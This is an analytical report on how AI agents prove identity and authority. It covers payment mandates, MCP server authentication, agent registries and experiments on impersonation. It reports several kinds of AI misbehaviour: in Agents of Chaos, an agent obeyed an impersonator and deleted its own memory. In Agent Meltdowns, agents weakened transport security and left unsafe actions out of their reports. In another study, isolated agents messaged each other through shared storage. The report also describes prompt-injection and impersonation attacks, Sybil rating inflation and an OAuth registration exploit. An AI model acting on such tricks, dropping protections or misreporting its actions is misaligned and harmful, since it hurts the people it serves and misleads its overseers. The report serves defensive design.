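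Payment companies have taken this furthest, probably because a purchase has a price, a seller and a list of items that software can compare. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. Its main document is the mandate, a signed statement of what the user allows. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a closed mandate covers one specific transaction, while an open mandate sets conditions for a purchase still to come. If the engineer is at her screen, she can approve a closed mandate for the exact room and price. If she wants the agent to book while she is away, the process runs as follows:

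1. The travel agent drafts the conditions, for instance a room at one of three named hotels for up to $200.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows her the conditions. Once she approves, it creates signed open mandates that name the agent's key.
3. The agent later chooses a room, and the hotel signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price.
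4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a fingerprint of that checkout.
5. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together, and the recipients check that the purchase meets the conditions.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. The hotel receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the engineer is buying. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, receives a payment mandate, which covers how much she is paying and to whom. Any recipient must reject a mandate with a condition it doesn't recognise. This is a good rule because an agent could otherwise evade a limit by shopping where nobody recognised that limit.

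AP2 treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, so it keeps the key that signs for the user out of the agent's reach. Its rule against double spending is weaker because it relies on the agent to comply. Under that rule, an agent may not present a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. The credential provider is in a better position to catch a repeat because it checks each payment mandate before releasing card details. The current version also leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope, so it covers the engineer's grant to the travel agent but not the $200 passed to the hotel agent.

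Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), an early draft that the company developed with Google, has a similar structure in three signed layers:

- The credential provider signs a credential that names the key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
- The device signs the user's limits and names the agent's key. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
- The agent signs the final purchase, in one part for the card network and one for the merchant. These last about five minutes, and a shared fingerprint shows that both concern the same checkout.

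A thief who copies the last layer can use it for only one purchase, within about five minutes. The agent's private key would be far more useful to a thief, who could use it until the middle layer expires.

Only some of the limits in Verifiable Intent are enforceable. Verifiers can check the amount, payee and merchant, but product name, brand, colour and size are included only as context. An agent told to buy size 9 shoes could buy size 8, and the chain would still verify. Fourez (2026), writing for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says the record will help everyone resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The record should help establish what the user authorised, but the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, so someone else must decide who pays for the wrong shoes.

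Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is closer to an identity check. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an agent signs its web request so that a merchant can recognise it as Visa-approved. The protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen, writing for Cloudflare in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain that it adds a Visa-hosted directory of registered agents' keys, a single-use number in each signature, and a tag showing whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. Their sample signature lasts an hour and covers the host name and the page, but no price or spending limit. Visa also defines signatures for recognising the customer and for payment. The basic signature would show the hotel that Visa has registered the agent, but not that the engineer agreed to pay $180.

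The two approaches work together. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses Web Bot Auth to recognise registered agents, and in March 2026 Mastercard planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay. Registration gives the card networks some control over which agents can shop.

### The confused deputy

An agent can pass all these checks while working for the wrong person. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its valid authority on their behalf. The assistant on GitHub that leaked private code was one. Suppose the hotel agent reads a listing with hidden instructions to book a $199 room at a property the attacker owns. The agent signs with its key and stays within its limit, so the property's payment company finds the whole chain valid.

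Narrow permissions limit the damage an attacker can do. If the engineer had given her agent a company card with a $10,000 limit, the attacker could have taken that much, but the hotel agent can lose at most $200. If her grant also names three hotels, the attacker gets nothing without controlling one of them. South and colleagues stress that such limits hold even when someone has tricked the model, because ordinary software enforces them.

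An agent can still be misused within its limits. A dishonest hotel on the approved list can sell her a room she doesn't need. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read her calendar and send messages to hotels can be tricked into putting the calendar in a message, without exceeding either permission.

Other proposals address parts of this problem. The IETF's *AIP* (2026), an individual draft on agent identity, treats preventing such tricks as out of scope but provides for immediate revocation of a compromised agent, which helps once someone has noticed the compromise. The IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), another individual draft, ties tokens to a checksum of the agent's instructions, tools and configuration. This would expose an altered agent but wouldn't catch the malicious listing, because the agent reads the listing as data and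 its configuration stays the same.

A server can be a confused deputy too. Zhou and colleagues point out that an MCP server often plays two roles, accepting tokens from its own clients while acting as a client of another service. Suppose the engineer reaches her calendar through such a server. She approved the server last month, so the calendar company no longer asks for her consent. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives his own website as the return address, and sends the engineer a link that starts a login. When she clicks it, the calendar company grants access without a prompt because she has already approved the server. The MCP server then sends its own approval code to the attacker's website, and he exchanges the code for a token. A narrower scope would limit what he could do with the calendar, but to keep him out, the server has to get the engineer's approval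 for each new client before it contacts the calendar company.

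## How often are agents' credentials checked today?

Researchers can scan the internet for servers that demand a credential and for agents that publish one. They can rarely see whether the recipient of a credential checks it, because the check happens inside the recipient's own software. The 2026 field measurements therefore cover the supply of credentials much better than how often recipients check them.

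### MCP servers

The largest count of servers that ask for a credential covers MCP servers. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported finding 28,715 candidate addresses through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

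| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server that requires no credential lets any program that finds it use its tools. The other servers reject callers that present no credential. The table measures only whether a credential is required, so it doesn't show whether these servers would also reject a forged or expired one.

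The danger is probably smaller than the 40.55 per cent figure suggests, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. They don't report how many they inspected, so it's impossible to say how common the dangerous ones are. One of the dangerous servers was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

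A server that requires OAuth may still let the wrong people in. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, for a total of 325. In 96.6 per cent of the servers, the flaws involved automatic registration. Many of the flaws could let an attacker read private data or take over a user's account.

These 119 servers aren't a random sample of the 2,428, however. The tests needed automatic registration, the feature that had the most flaws, and only 1,118 servers advertised it. Zhou and colleagues then removed 387 as duplicates, 573 as untestable and a few as invalid. The untestable group included 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which are probably among the better protected. The share of flawed servers among all those that use OAuth is therefore probably lower than 100 per cent, though nobody has measured it.

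The headline figure is worse in a later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), which found that 91.8 per cent of the servers it tested lacked OAuth. Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scans. He confirmed 640 servers and tested the behaviour of 414.

Padilla's figure includes servers that ask for a fixed key as well as those that ask for no credentials, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues' table is 69.55 per cent, which combines both groups. Their 40.55 per cent covers only servers that ask for no credentials.

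That still leaves a gap of 22 percentage points, which the choice of servers may explain. It's hard to test a server's tools from outside if the server requires a login, so the 414 tested servers may include too many open ones. About 380 of the 414 lacked OAuth. If all 226 untested servers used OAuth, 59 per cent of the 640 would lack it, and if none did, 95 per cent would. Zhou and colleagues' 69.55 per cent falls within that range, so the two studies may be consistent.

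Padilla confirmed 464 of these servers in his third round, and 41.6 per cent of them had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, which fits with the many demonstrations that Zhou and colleagues found. Some of the open servers are still dangerous while they are online. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands on the server's machine without any access control.

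Both studies count servers rather than requests, so they give a weekend experiment the same weight as a bank's server. If agents send most of their requests to a few well-run services, the share of requests that are checked could be much higher than the share of servers that require a check.

### Agent Cards

Far fewer organisations publish A2A Agent Cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card at A2A's fixed path from each of the 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 cards that contained all eight required fields, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The method misses cards that companies keep on internal networks or in private catalogues, and probably many on subdomains.

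Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for cards among companies that already deal with programs as customers, where cards should be more common. In July 2026 he checked all 22,341 web hosts in a catalogue he runs of companies that offer interfaces for other people's software to use. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers, about 0.3 per cent, had a card. Fifteen of the 65 kept the card only at an old path where a current A2A client wouldn't look.

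Lane also found that only 10 of the 65 cards passed all his structural checks. These checks may be too strict, because he faults some cards for using a field called supportedInterfaces, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list among the fields that version 1.0 requires. Several of the cards that passed led to MCP servers. Lane concludes that companies use the card as a general way to advertise what their software can do, so even this small count may overstate how many agents accept work through A2A.

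Neither study reports how many cards carry a signature or how many clients check signatures. The two numbers could differ widely. According to AG2's documentation, for example, signing a card and verifying one are separate settings in that framework, and the programmer has to turn on each of them.

### ERC-8004 and fake identities in open registries

Registrations are plentiful where anyone can create one cheaply. ERC-8004 defines three public registries on a blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The reputation registry holds ratings from other parties. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the computation.

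*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. It reports 173,473 registrations but no working validation registry on any of the three, so the strongest form of evidence in the design did not yet exist.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
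| No link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Suspected fake reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing suspect ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registrations, or 7 per cent, have a valid description that lists a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services "live" in their summary, but they checked only whether the file listed a service, not whether the service answered. The share with a working service could therefore be lower.

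An empty registration isn't necessarily fraudulent. Some people reserve a number before their agent is ready, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 registrations on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to the number of agents.

The ratings are less trustworthy than the registrations. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating their own agent, but it identifies the owner only by a blockchain address, and anyone can create another address. Posing as many independent parties is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing each reviewer's address back to the address that first sent it money, and treated reviewers with a common source of funds as suspect.

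A platform might fund accounts for many genuine customers, so shared funding doesn't prove fraud. But an innocent explanation is less likely for the largest groups, whose members moved through long lists of agents and gave similar scores with the same labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers posted all 29,444 ratings. Across the three chains, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer ever dealt with the agent.

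It costs almost nothing to improve a score. Suppose ratings run up to 100 and an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. To raise the average to a target *t*, an attacker needs *k* perfect ratings, where

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each chain needed only one, so reaching 90 usually costs only as much as posting a single rating. On Base, posting a rating costs $0.0027, and the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times as much.

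An attacker can do even more because the registry accepts negative ratings and ratings above 100. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

The designers of ERC-8004 anticipated some of this. They warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect users to choose reviewers they trust or rely on outside services that score agents more carefully. That is reasonable, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services needed to vouch for reviewers didn't exist yet. Until they do, the impostor in the bearing offer could register an agent under a plausible name and buy it an excellent reputation for less than the price of a stamp. A purchasing agent that treated the registration and high score as evidence would be worse off than if it hadn't checked.

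The study counts the identities issued, and here each registrant in effect issues its own. It doesn't count how often an agent checks a registry before dealing with an unfamiliar agent, or how often it refuses to deal with one because of what it finds.

### Web agents and the sites they visit

Few web agents signed their requests in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, lists only one that did, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. More operators may have started signing since, especially now that Visa and Mastercard have built on Web Bot Auth. The index doesn't measure how many websites check ChatGPT Agent's signature.

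Much of the checking probably happens at Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and its customers' websites. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, describe two Cloudflare programmes that recognise registered bots and agents, partly by checking signatures against registered keys. They note that a valid signature doesn't show that a language model is taking part, since a simple script can use the same key.

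None of the studies here counts the operators that sign or the sites that verify signatures across the web. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, who write for Cloudflare, report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20 per cent of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. This gives a rough idea of how many sites could have signatures checked for them, but not of how many do. They also don't report how many agents sign or how many sites refuse unsigned agents.

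There is better evidence about an older kind of proof. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They visited each page as Chrome, then again with only the name in the User-Agent line changed. They counted a refusal only if the site had let Chrome in on every visit around the same time.

| Name the visitor gave | Sites that refused it |
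|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% |

Anthropic and OpenAI use the last two names when their systems fetch a page for a user. Chen and colleagues could not prove either name, so a site that refused them could have been rejecting an impostor or blocking all AI agents.

To find out which, they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their false Claude-User. It retrieved 77 per cent. The sites blocked it on only 2 per cent, and in most of the remaining cases the fetcher itself declined to proceed because of the site's stated rules or an opt-out. So the real agent could retrieve most of the pages that had been refused to an imitation, which means that someone had checked the visitor's claim and acted on the result. This is the clearest field evidence for the last two of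 the four events.

It's less clear what the sites were checking. The real fetcher connects from network addresses that Anthropic publishes, and it uses different software from the imitation. Chen and colleagues couldn't separate these two effects. They tested only one company's fetcher and didn't test signatures. A small developer who rents a cloud machine has no published address range of its own and would probably be treated like the imitation.

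Many sites, or the companies that protect them, ask for proof from a visitor that claims to be a famous agent, but let it in if it poses as a person. When the same program gave its name as Chrome, 61 per cent of the refusals of AI names disappeared. An impostor would therefore do better to visit the pump maker's ordering portal as an ordinary customer than as ChatGPT. The table also shows that 94 per cent of sites admitted a bot that nobody had heard of.

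Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found the same weakness with a different test in *FP-Agent*. They had seven AI browsing agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The researchers' own classifier caught all seven, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Several, for instance, pasted whole passages where a person would have typed. Sites could use such clues to spot agents that hide what they are, at least until agents learn to imitate people better. But the clues can at most identify the product that is visiting, not the company it is buying for.

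### Which events the figures count

| Measurement | Event it counts | Main thing it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MCP servers (Zhou and colleagues) | Refusing callers that present nothing | Whether servers reject forged credentials |
| MCP servers (Padilla) | Asking for OAuth | What the untested servers ask for |
| Agent Cards (Guirao Aguilera and colleagues; Lane) | Publishing a description | How many are signed, and who checks |
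| ERC-8004 (Xiong and colleagues) | Issuing, by the registrants themselves | Whether anyone consults the registry |
| Signed web requests (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*) | Presenting | How many sites check |
| Refusals by websites (Chen and colleagues) | Checking and acting on failure | Which proof the sites relied on |

Credentials are rarest where they would be most useful to a stranger. One agent in 30 signed its requests, and a search of 36.1 million domains found 310 agent cards, signed or unsigned. The registry with 173,473 entries is large partly because an entry requires little.

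All the evidence on checking comes from servers and websites that agents visit. None of it covers one agent checking another, as the purchasing agent would have to do with the bearing offer. A researcher could measure this by publishing Agent Cards with deliberately broken signatures and counting the agents that connect anyway. But so few cards are in use that attracting enough agents for a meaningful count might take a long time.

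## Do language-model agents check identity claims on their own?

Nobody has counted how often deployed agents check each other, but several experiments from 2026 show how language models handle false or unproved claims on their own.

The purchasing agent could handle the bearing offer in two ways. In the first, an ordinary program checks the signature before the language model sees the message. The same message always gets the same pass or fail result, and an impostor can't improve his chances by writing a more persuasive one.

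In the second, the model reads the message and judges whether it came from the manufacturer. It relies on the sender's name, the tone, a mention of last month's order, and anything else in its context (the text available to it when it answers). The impostor writes much of that text. The model can also judge the same claim differently tomorrow, because the rest of the context will have changed.

Some designs fall in between, giving the model a checking tool it can choose to call. Code performs the check, but a persuasive message can still convince the model that the check is unnecessary.

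### A copied display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave in a live laboratory. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and people could reach it by email or on Discord, a chat service. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Ash, one of the Kimi agents, had an owner called Chris. A researcher asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account still had the researcher's user ID, which Discord assigns permanently.

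The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash accepted the claim of ownership. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher could also rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

Ash had caught the first attempt only because it had already seen that account under another name. The new channel had no history, so Ash no longer had its earlier refusals or the evidence behind them, and it relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. A program that compared each sender's ID with a stored value would have caught both attempts. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would apply in every channel.

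After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to give Ash a false accusation against a made-up person. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its mailing list and to others.

These case studies show that impersonating an agent's owner can work and how much damage it can do, but they don't measure how often it works. Several researchers tried and failed before one succeeded, and the agents also rejected other tricks, such as fake system broadcasts.

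### From "cannot verify" to "verified"

A model can also state the right rule and then break it a few messages later. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers. All five declined to accept this without proof. The user then asked each model to write ten questions that would tell a developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for a verdict.

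| Model | Response to the request for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused to write one | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Wrote one, but only as a test of knowledge | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Wrote one and graded the answers | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrote one and graded the answers | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Wrote one and graded the answers | Accepted the user as its developer |

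Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Mistral's questions were about an undisclosed dataset and private details of its deployment, but the model had no records to check the answers against, so it could judge only whether they sounded like a developer's.

The purchasing agent would do slightly better to ask the seller for the part numbers on the last invoice, because it could look those up. But a correct answer would show only that the sender had seen the invoice.

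The false verdicts had limited effects. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status gave no extra access, though this is only their own account of what they would do. Llama claimed to see hidden details of the system it was running on, but refused when the user asked for server names and secret keys. The models had no tools to misuse. Abbas and Xu don't report how many times they ran each conversation, so the table shows one observed outcome per model, not a failure rate.

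A model's verdict on an identity claim may do more harm if other software saves it. If an agent's memory contains "role: developer, status: verified", a later step may treat this as an established fact, although the only source is the model's own quiz.

### Losing the word "unverified"

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measures what happens when a warning is dropped as one model passes information to another. In the main test, a model acting as a safety monitor read a note about a proposed action, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, and approved or refused the action. One version of the note began "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized". The other simply stated that the action was authorized. Hu wrote 40 actions for the test, all of which a monitor should refuse or escalate unless someone has verified the authorization.

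| Monitor | Approval with the warning | Approval without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% |

The table shows five of the eleven monitors. Mistral-7B failed in a different way, approving every action even when the note marked the claim as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 per cent of the actions when the note contained no claim of authorization, and 99 per cent when it contained a claim marked as unverified.

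The warning often disappears without any attacker, because agents shorten their notes to save space. When Hu tested five models on this task, they lost the warning's meaning in 36 to 90 per cent of the notes. Hu also ran a whole chain, in which one model summarised the request, another stored it in memory and a third decided whether to approve it. The third model approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions, compared with at most 5 per cent when it had the original note.

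Keeping the warning only partly solves the problem, because the monitors in that chain then also refused 47 to 100 per cent of harmless requests. The word seems to have made them more cautious about everything. Hu also explicitly told monitors to reject unverified authorization, which left some models vulnerable and made others refuse legitimate requests.

He recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, so that no model has to pass it on in prose. Abbas and Xu want a similar record for identity. It would state the role, who confirmed it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, in fields that a model's text can't create or upgrade.

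Most of Hu's monitors had only 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so his percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. Lost context doesn't depend on size in the same way, because even a better model can't consider a warning it never receives, as happened to Ash in the private channel.

### Trusting a label

Companies increasingly have one agent, the orchestrator, divide a job among several subagents and decide whose answer to use. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the subagents' displayed identities influence that choice. They built 1,890 tasks in which one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three worked for the user. They tried eight orchestrating models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, in up to three software frameworks each, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

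In some tasks, the orchestrator saw whether each subagent belonged to its own model family. In others, Mao and colleagues reversed these labels, so that a subagent from another family appeared as a relative and the other way round. For the eight systems in the main framework, the results were:

| What happened in the task | True family labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
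| It gave the risky subagent part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| The risky response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The difference in the last row is 7 percentage points. That row matters more for safety than the first, which has attracted the most attention. Some of the difference could come from the models rather than the labels, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the labels.

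When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 48 to 100 per cent across the 16 systems. This finding is narrow because contradicting evidence often never arrived, and only 760 of the 27,826 runs fell into the category where a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction.

Mao and colleagues tested proof of identity with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, by attesting that identity labels were genuine. On a scale from 0 to 100, harm at the end of the task rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one framework, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and from 16.7 to 16.9 in the third. They attribute this to proof making labels more credible to an orchestrator that already gave them too much weight. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, more than any other remedy they tried, but final harm still rose slightly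 in two of the three frameworks.

This complicates the case for credentials but doesn't refute it. The labels identified a model family, which is little evidence of whether advice is safe, while a supplier's credential identifies a company that the pump maker can hold to a deal. But a model could make the same mistake in a purchase. If the purchasing agent's software told the model only that the seller was "verified", the model might check the price or the delivery terms less carefully. It would be safer to tell the model exactly what the check established, for example that the manufacturer has authorized this agent to accept orders up to $50,000.

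### Agents that built their own check

In one observed case, agents set up an identity check without anyone asking them to. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes the case, drawing on an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared storage area, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

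Any agent could post under any name. One agent recorded that it had "accidentally impersonated" another and triggered a response it didn't want. Another agent noted that the names were unauthenticated. Some agents then posted public keys next to their names and signed their later messages.

About 19 of the 1,200 agents (less than 2 per cent) posted keys, and they signed several hundred messages. Some agents verified signatures, but inconsistently. Simon doesn't report how many agents checked, or whether any of them rejected a message because its signature failed. He also can't say whether the signatures improved the agents' coordination.

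The keys could show only that the same holder had come back, as with any identifier that nobody else vouches for. An agent could still have taken a false name and posted the first key under that name.

So models can recognise the problem and already know the standard remedy, which is more than the other experiments would suggest. But most of the agents didn't use it, and even those that did failed to check every time. A program that tests each message on arrival doesn't have this weakness. These findings may not generalise, because they come from a single episode among agents from one company, and Simon worked from published accounts without the full transcripts.

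### When a check fails

On balance, the evidence favours checking identity in code outside the model. In the experiments, models went wrong because they relied on text that a stranger had written or another model had shortened. A signature test or a comparison with a stored ID doesn't depend on such text. This conclusion is partly an inference, because none of these studies tested both kinds of check against the same impostors. Code can be wrong too, as the flawed OAuth servers showed, but an engineer can fix the flaw and expect the fix to hold in the next conversation.

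Even when code does the check, the model still decides what to do after a failed check, and some evidence suggests that agents handle obstacles badly. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a web page that no longer existed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, the agent took an unsafe action of at least medium severity while trying to finish the task. Agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports.

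One type of unsafe action was weakening transport security, the encryption and certificate checks that protect a web connection. With GPT-5 as the model, Jha and colleagues counted 70 cases in 480 runs where a page was missing, and 24 in 72 runs where the website rate-limited the agent. Neither error was a failed identity check, so the figures don't show how often an agent would override one, but agents sometimes dropped a protection unrelated to the problem they faced. The software framework around the model made a large difference. With a missing page and the same model, there were 37 cases in 120 runs in one framework and 3 in 120 in another.

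Browser agents can also fail to pass on security warnings. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents that browse the web for a user. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices*, six gave no safe-browsing warning at a known phishing test page, and two gave no warning when a site's certificate had been revoked. An ordinary browser would show such warnings to a person, who could then leave.

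For the pump maker, this suggests a division of labour. If the signature on the bearing offer fails, ordinary software should block the payment, and the model should have no means of switching off the check or paying by another route. The model can still choose what to do next:

- If the credential has expired, it can ask the seller for a new one.
- If it doesn't recognise the issuer, it can write to the manufacturer at the address on file.
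- If the signature doesn't match the text, it should stop dealing with the sender and alert a person.

The software has to report why a check failed, as well as the result, so that the model can choose a sensible response. A missing credential is harder to deal with, because a supplier that doesn't send one may be an impostor, but at present nearly every honest supplier wouldn't send the purchasing agent one either.

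## Why would an agent skip the check when few others make it?

If the pump maker's purchasing agent refused every offer without a credential, it would stop the impostor with the new bank account, but at present it would also turn away nearly every honest supplier. Refusing pays only if the pump maker saves more by avoiding impostors than it loses by turning away honest suppliers.

### The verifier's decision

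Suppose the agent places small orders for spare parts with sellers it doesn't know. Five quantities matter:

- *s*, the share of honest sellers that hold a credential the agent can check
- *q*, the share of all sellers that are impostors
- *v*, the gain from an honest deal
- *L*, the loss from a deal with an impostor
- *c*, the cost of a check

If the agent accepts everyone, its average result per seller is

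(1 − *q*)*v* − *qL*.

Under required checking, it deals only with honest sellers that hold a credential, and it pays for a check each time:

(1 − *q*)*sv* − *c*.

This assumes that no impostor passes the check and that a refused deal is worth nothing. Required checking then gives the better result if

*s* > 1 − (*qL* − *c*) / ((1 − *q*)*v*).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold, which here means the share of honest sellers that must hold credentials before it is worth requiring them.

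Nobody has measured these quantities for agents, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an honest deal earns an agent $10, an impostor costs it $100, a check costs 10 cents, and 2 per cent of sellers are impostors. An agent that accepts everyone earns an average of $9.80 − $2.00 = $7.80 per seller. An agent that requires the check earns $9.80 × *s* − $0.10, where *s* is the share of honest sellers with credentials. If half have them, that is only $4.80. Requiring the check earns more than accepting everyone once *s* passes about 81 per cent.

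An agent that makes the check loses most by turning away honest sellers who lack credentials. Among 1,000 sellers, 20 are impostors. If half of the 980 honest sellers hold credentials, the agent refuses the other 490 to keep out those 20. The price of the check hardly matters, and the threshold would still be 80 per cent if the check were free.

The threshold is very sensitive to the share of impostors:

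| Impostors among sellers | Result of accepting everyone | Adoption threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $9.89 | 100% |
| 1% | $8.90 | 91% |
| 2% | $7.80 | 81% |
| 5% | $4.50 | 48% |
| 10% | −$1.00 | None, since accepting everyone loses money |

The threshold also depends on what the agent can do after refusing a seller. If it could always buy the same part for $2 more from a seller with a credential, the threshold at 2 per cent impostors would fall from 81 per cent to about 3 per cent. But such sellers are hard to find when few hold credentials.

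The real value of *s* is probably far below 48 per cent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated their agents as separate identities. The rest ran them on shared keys or credentials made for people.

### What a check costs

Ten cents more than covers the computing for a check. Prakash (2026) reports in *AIP* that checking one signed token took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 in another. In a test where one agent delegated a task to another and both called a language model, creating, extending and checking the tokens took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086 per cent. He ran this test only ten times, but the language model took so much longer than the tokens that more runs would hardly change the comparison.

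Checks take longer when the verifier must handle several credential formats, but the delay would still barely slow a purchasing agent. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) describes a prototype that averaged 58.6 milliseconds over 1,200 requests, plus about 14 milliseconds for each extra link in the delegation chain.

Looking up keys and revocation status takes longer than testing signatures. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, estimates in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) that a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond to check if the verifier has stored this information, and several seconds if it has to fetch everything. For 28 million consumer purchases a day, the checks would occupy less than one server running all day with stored information, and thousands of servers without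 it. Large verifiers will therefore store the status, even though they will sometimes accept a credential that its issuer has just revoked.

GLEIF also warns that for very small payments between agents, the check could cost as much as the payment. It cites 3.1 million payments on one network, averaging $0.39. The warning looks overstated for payments of that size, because five seconds of time on a server that costs $10 a day cost about $0.0006. The delay is a bigger problem for an agent that makes thousands of payments a day.

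Live status checks also burden the issuer. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority for websites, handled about 340 billion status requests a month at its peak in 2025, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). It closed the service that August, partly to free up resources but mainly for privacy, since each request showed it which site someone at a particular network address was visiting. An issuer that answered live checks on agents could likewise learn whom its customers do business with.

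### What optional checking can and can't do

Optional checking avoids the cost of refusing honest sellers, but it doesn't stop impostors, who can present no credentials. If the agent treats every seller the same whatever the check shows, it gains what it would from accepting everyone, minus the cost of the checks. In the example where half the honest sellers hold credentials, the agent would do slightly better not to check, gaining $7.80 instead of about $7.75.

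Let's Encrypt used to answer browsers' requests to check whether a website's certificate had been revoked. Ristić (2025) writes in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that browsers either skipped this check or made it in a way that gave no security benefit. A browser that got no answer typically loaded the page anyway, so an attacker only had to block the answer.

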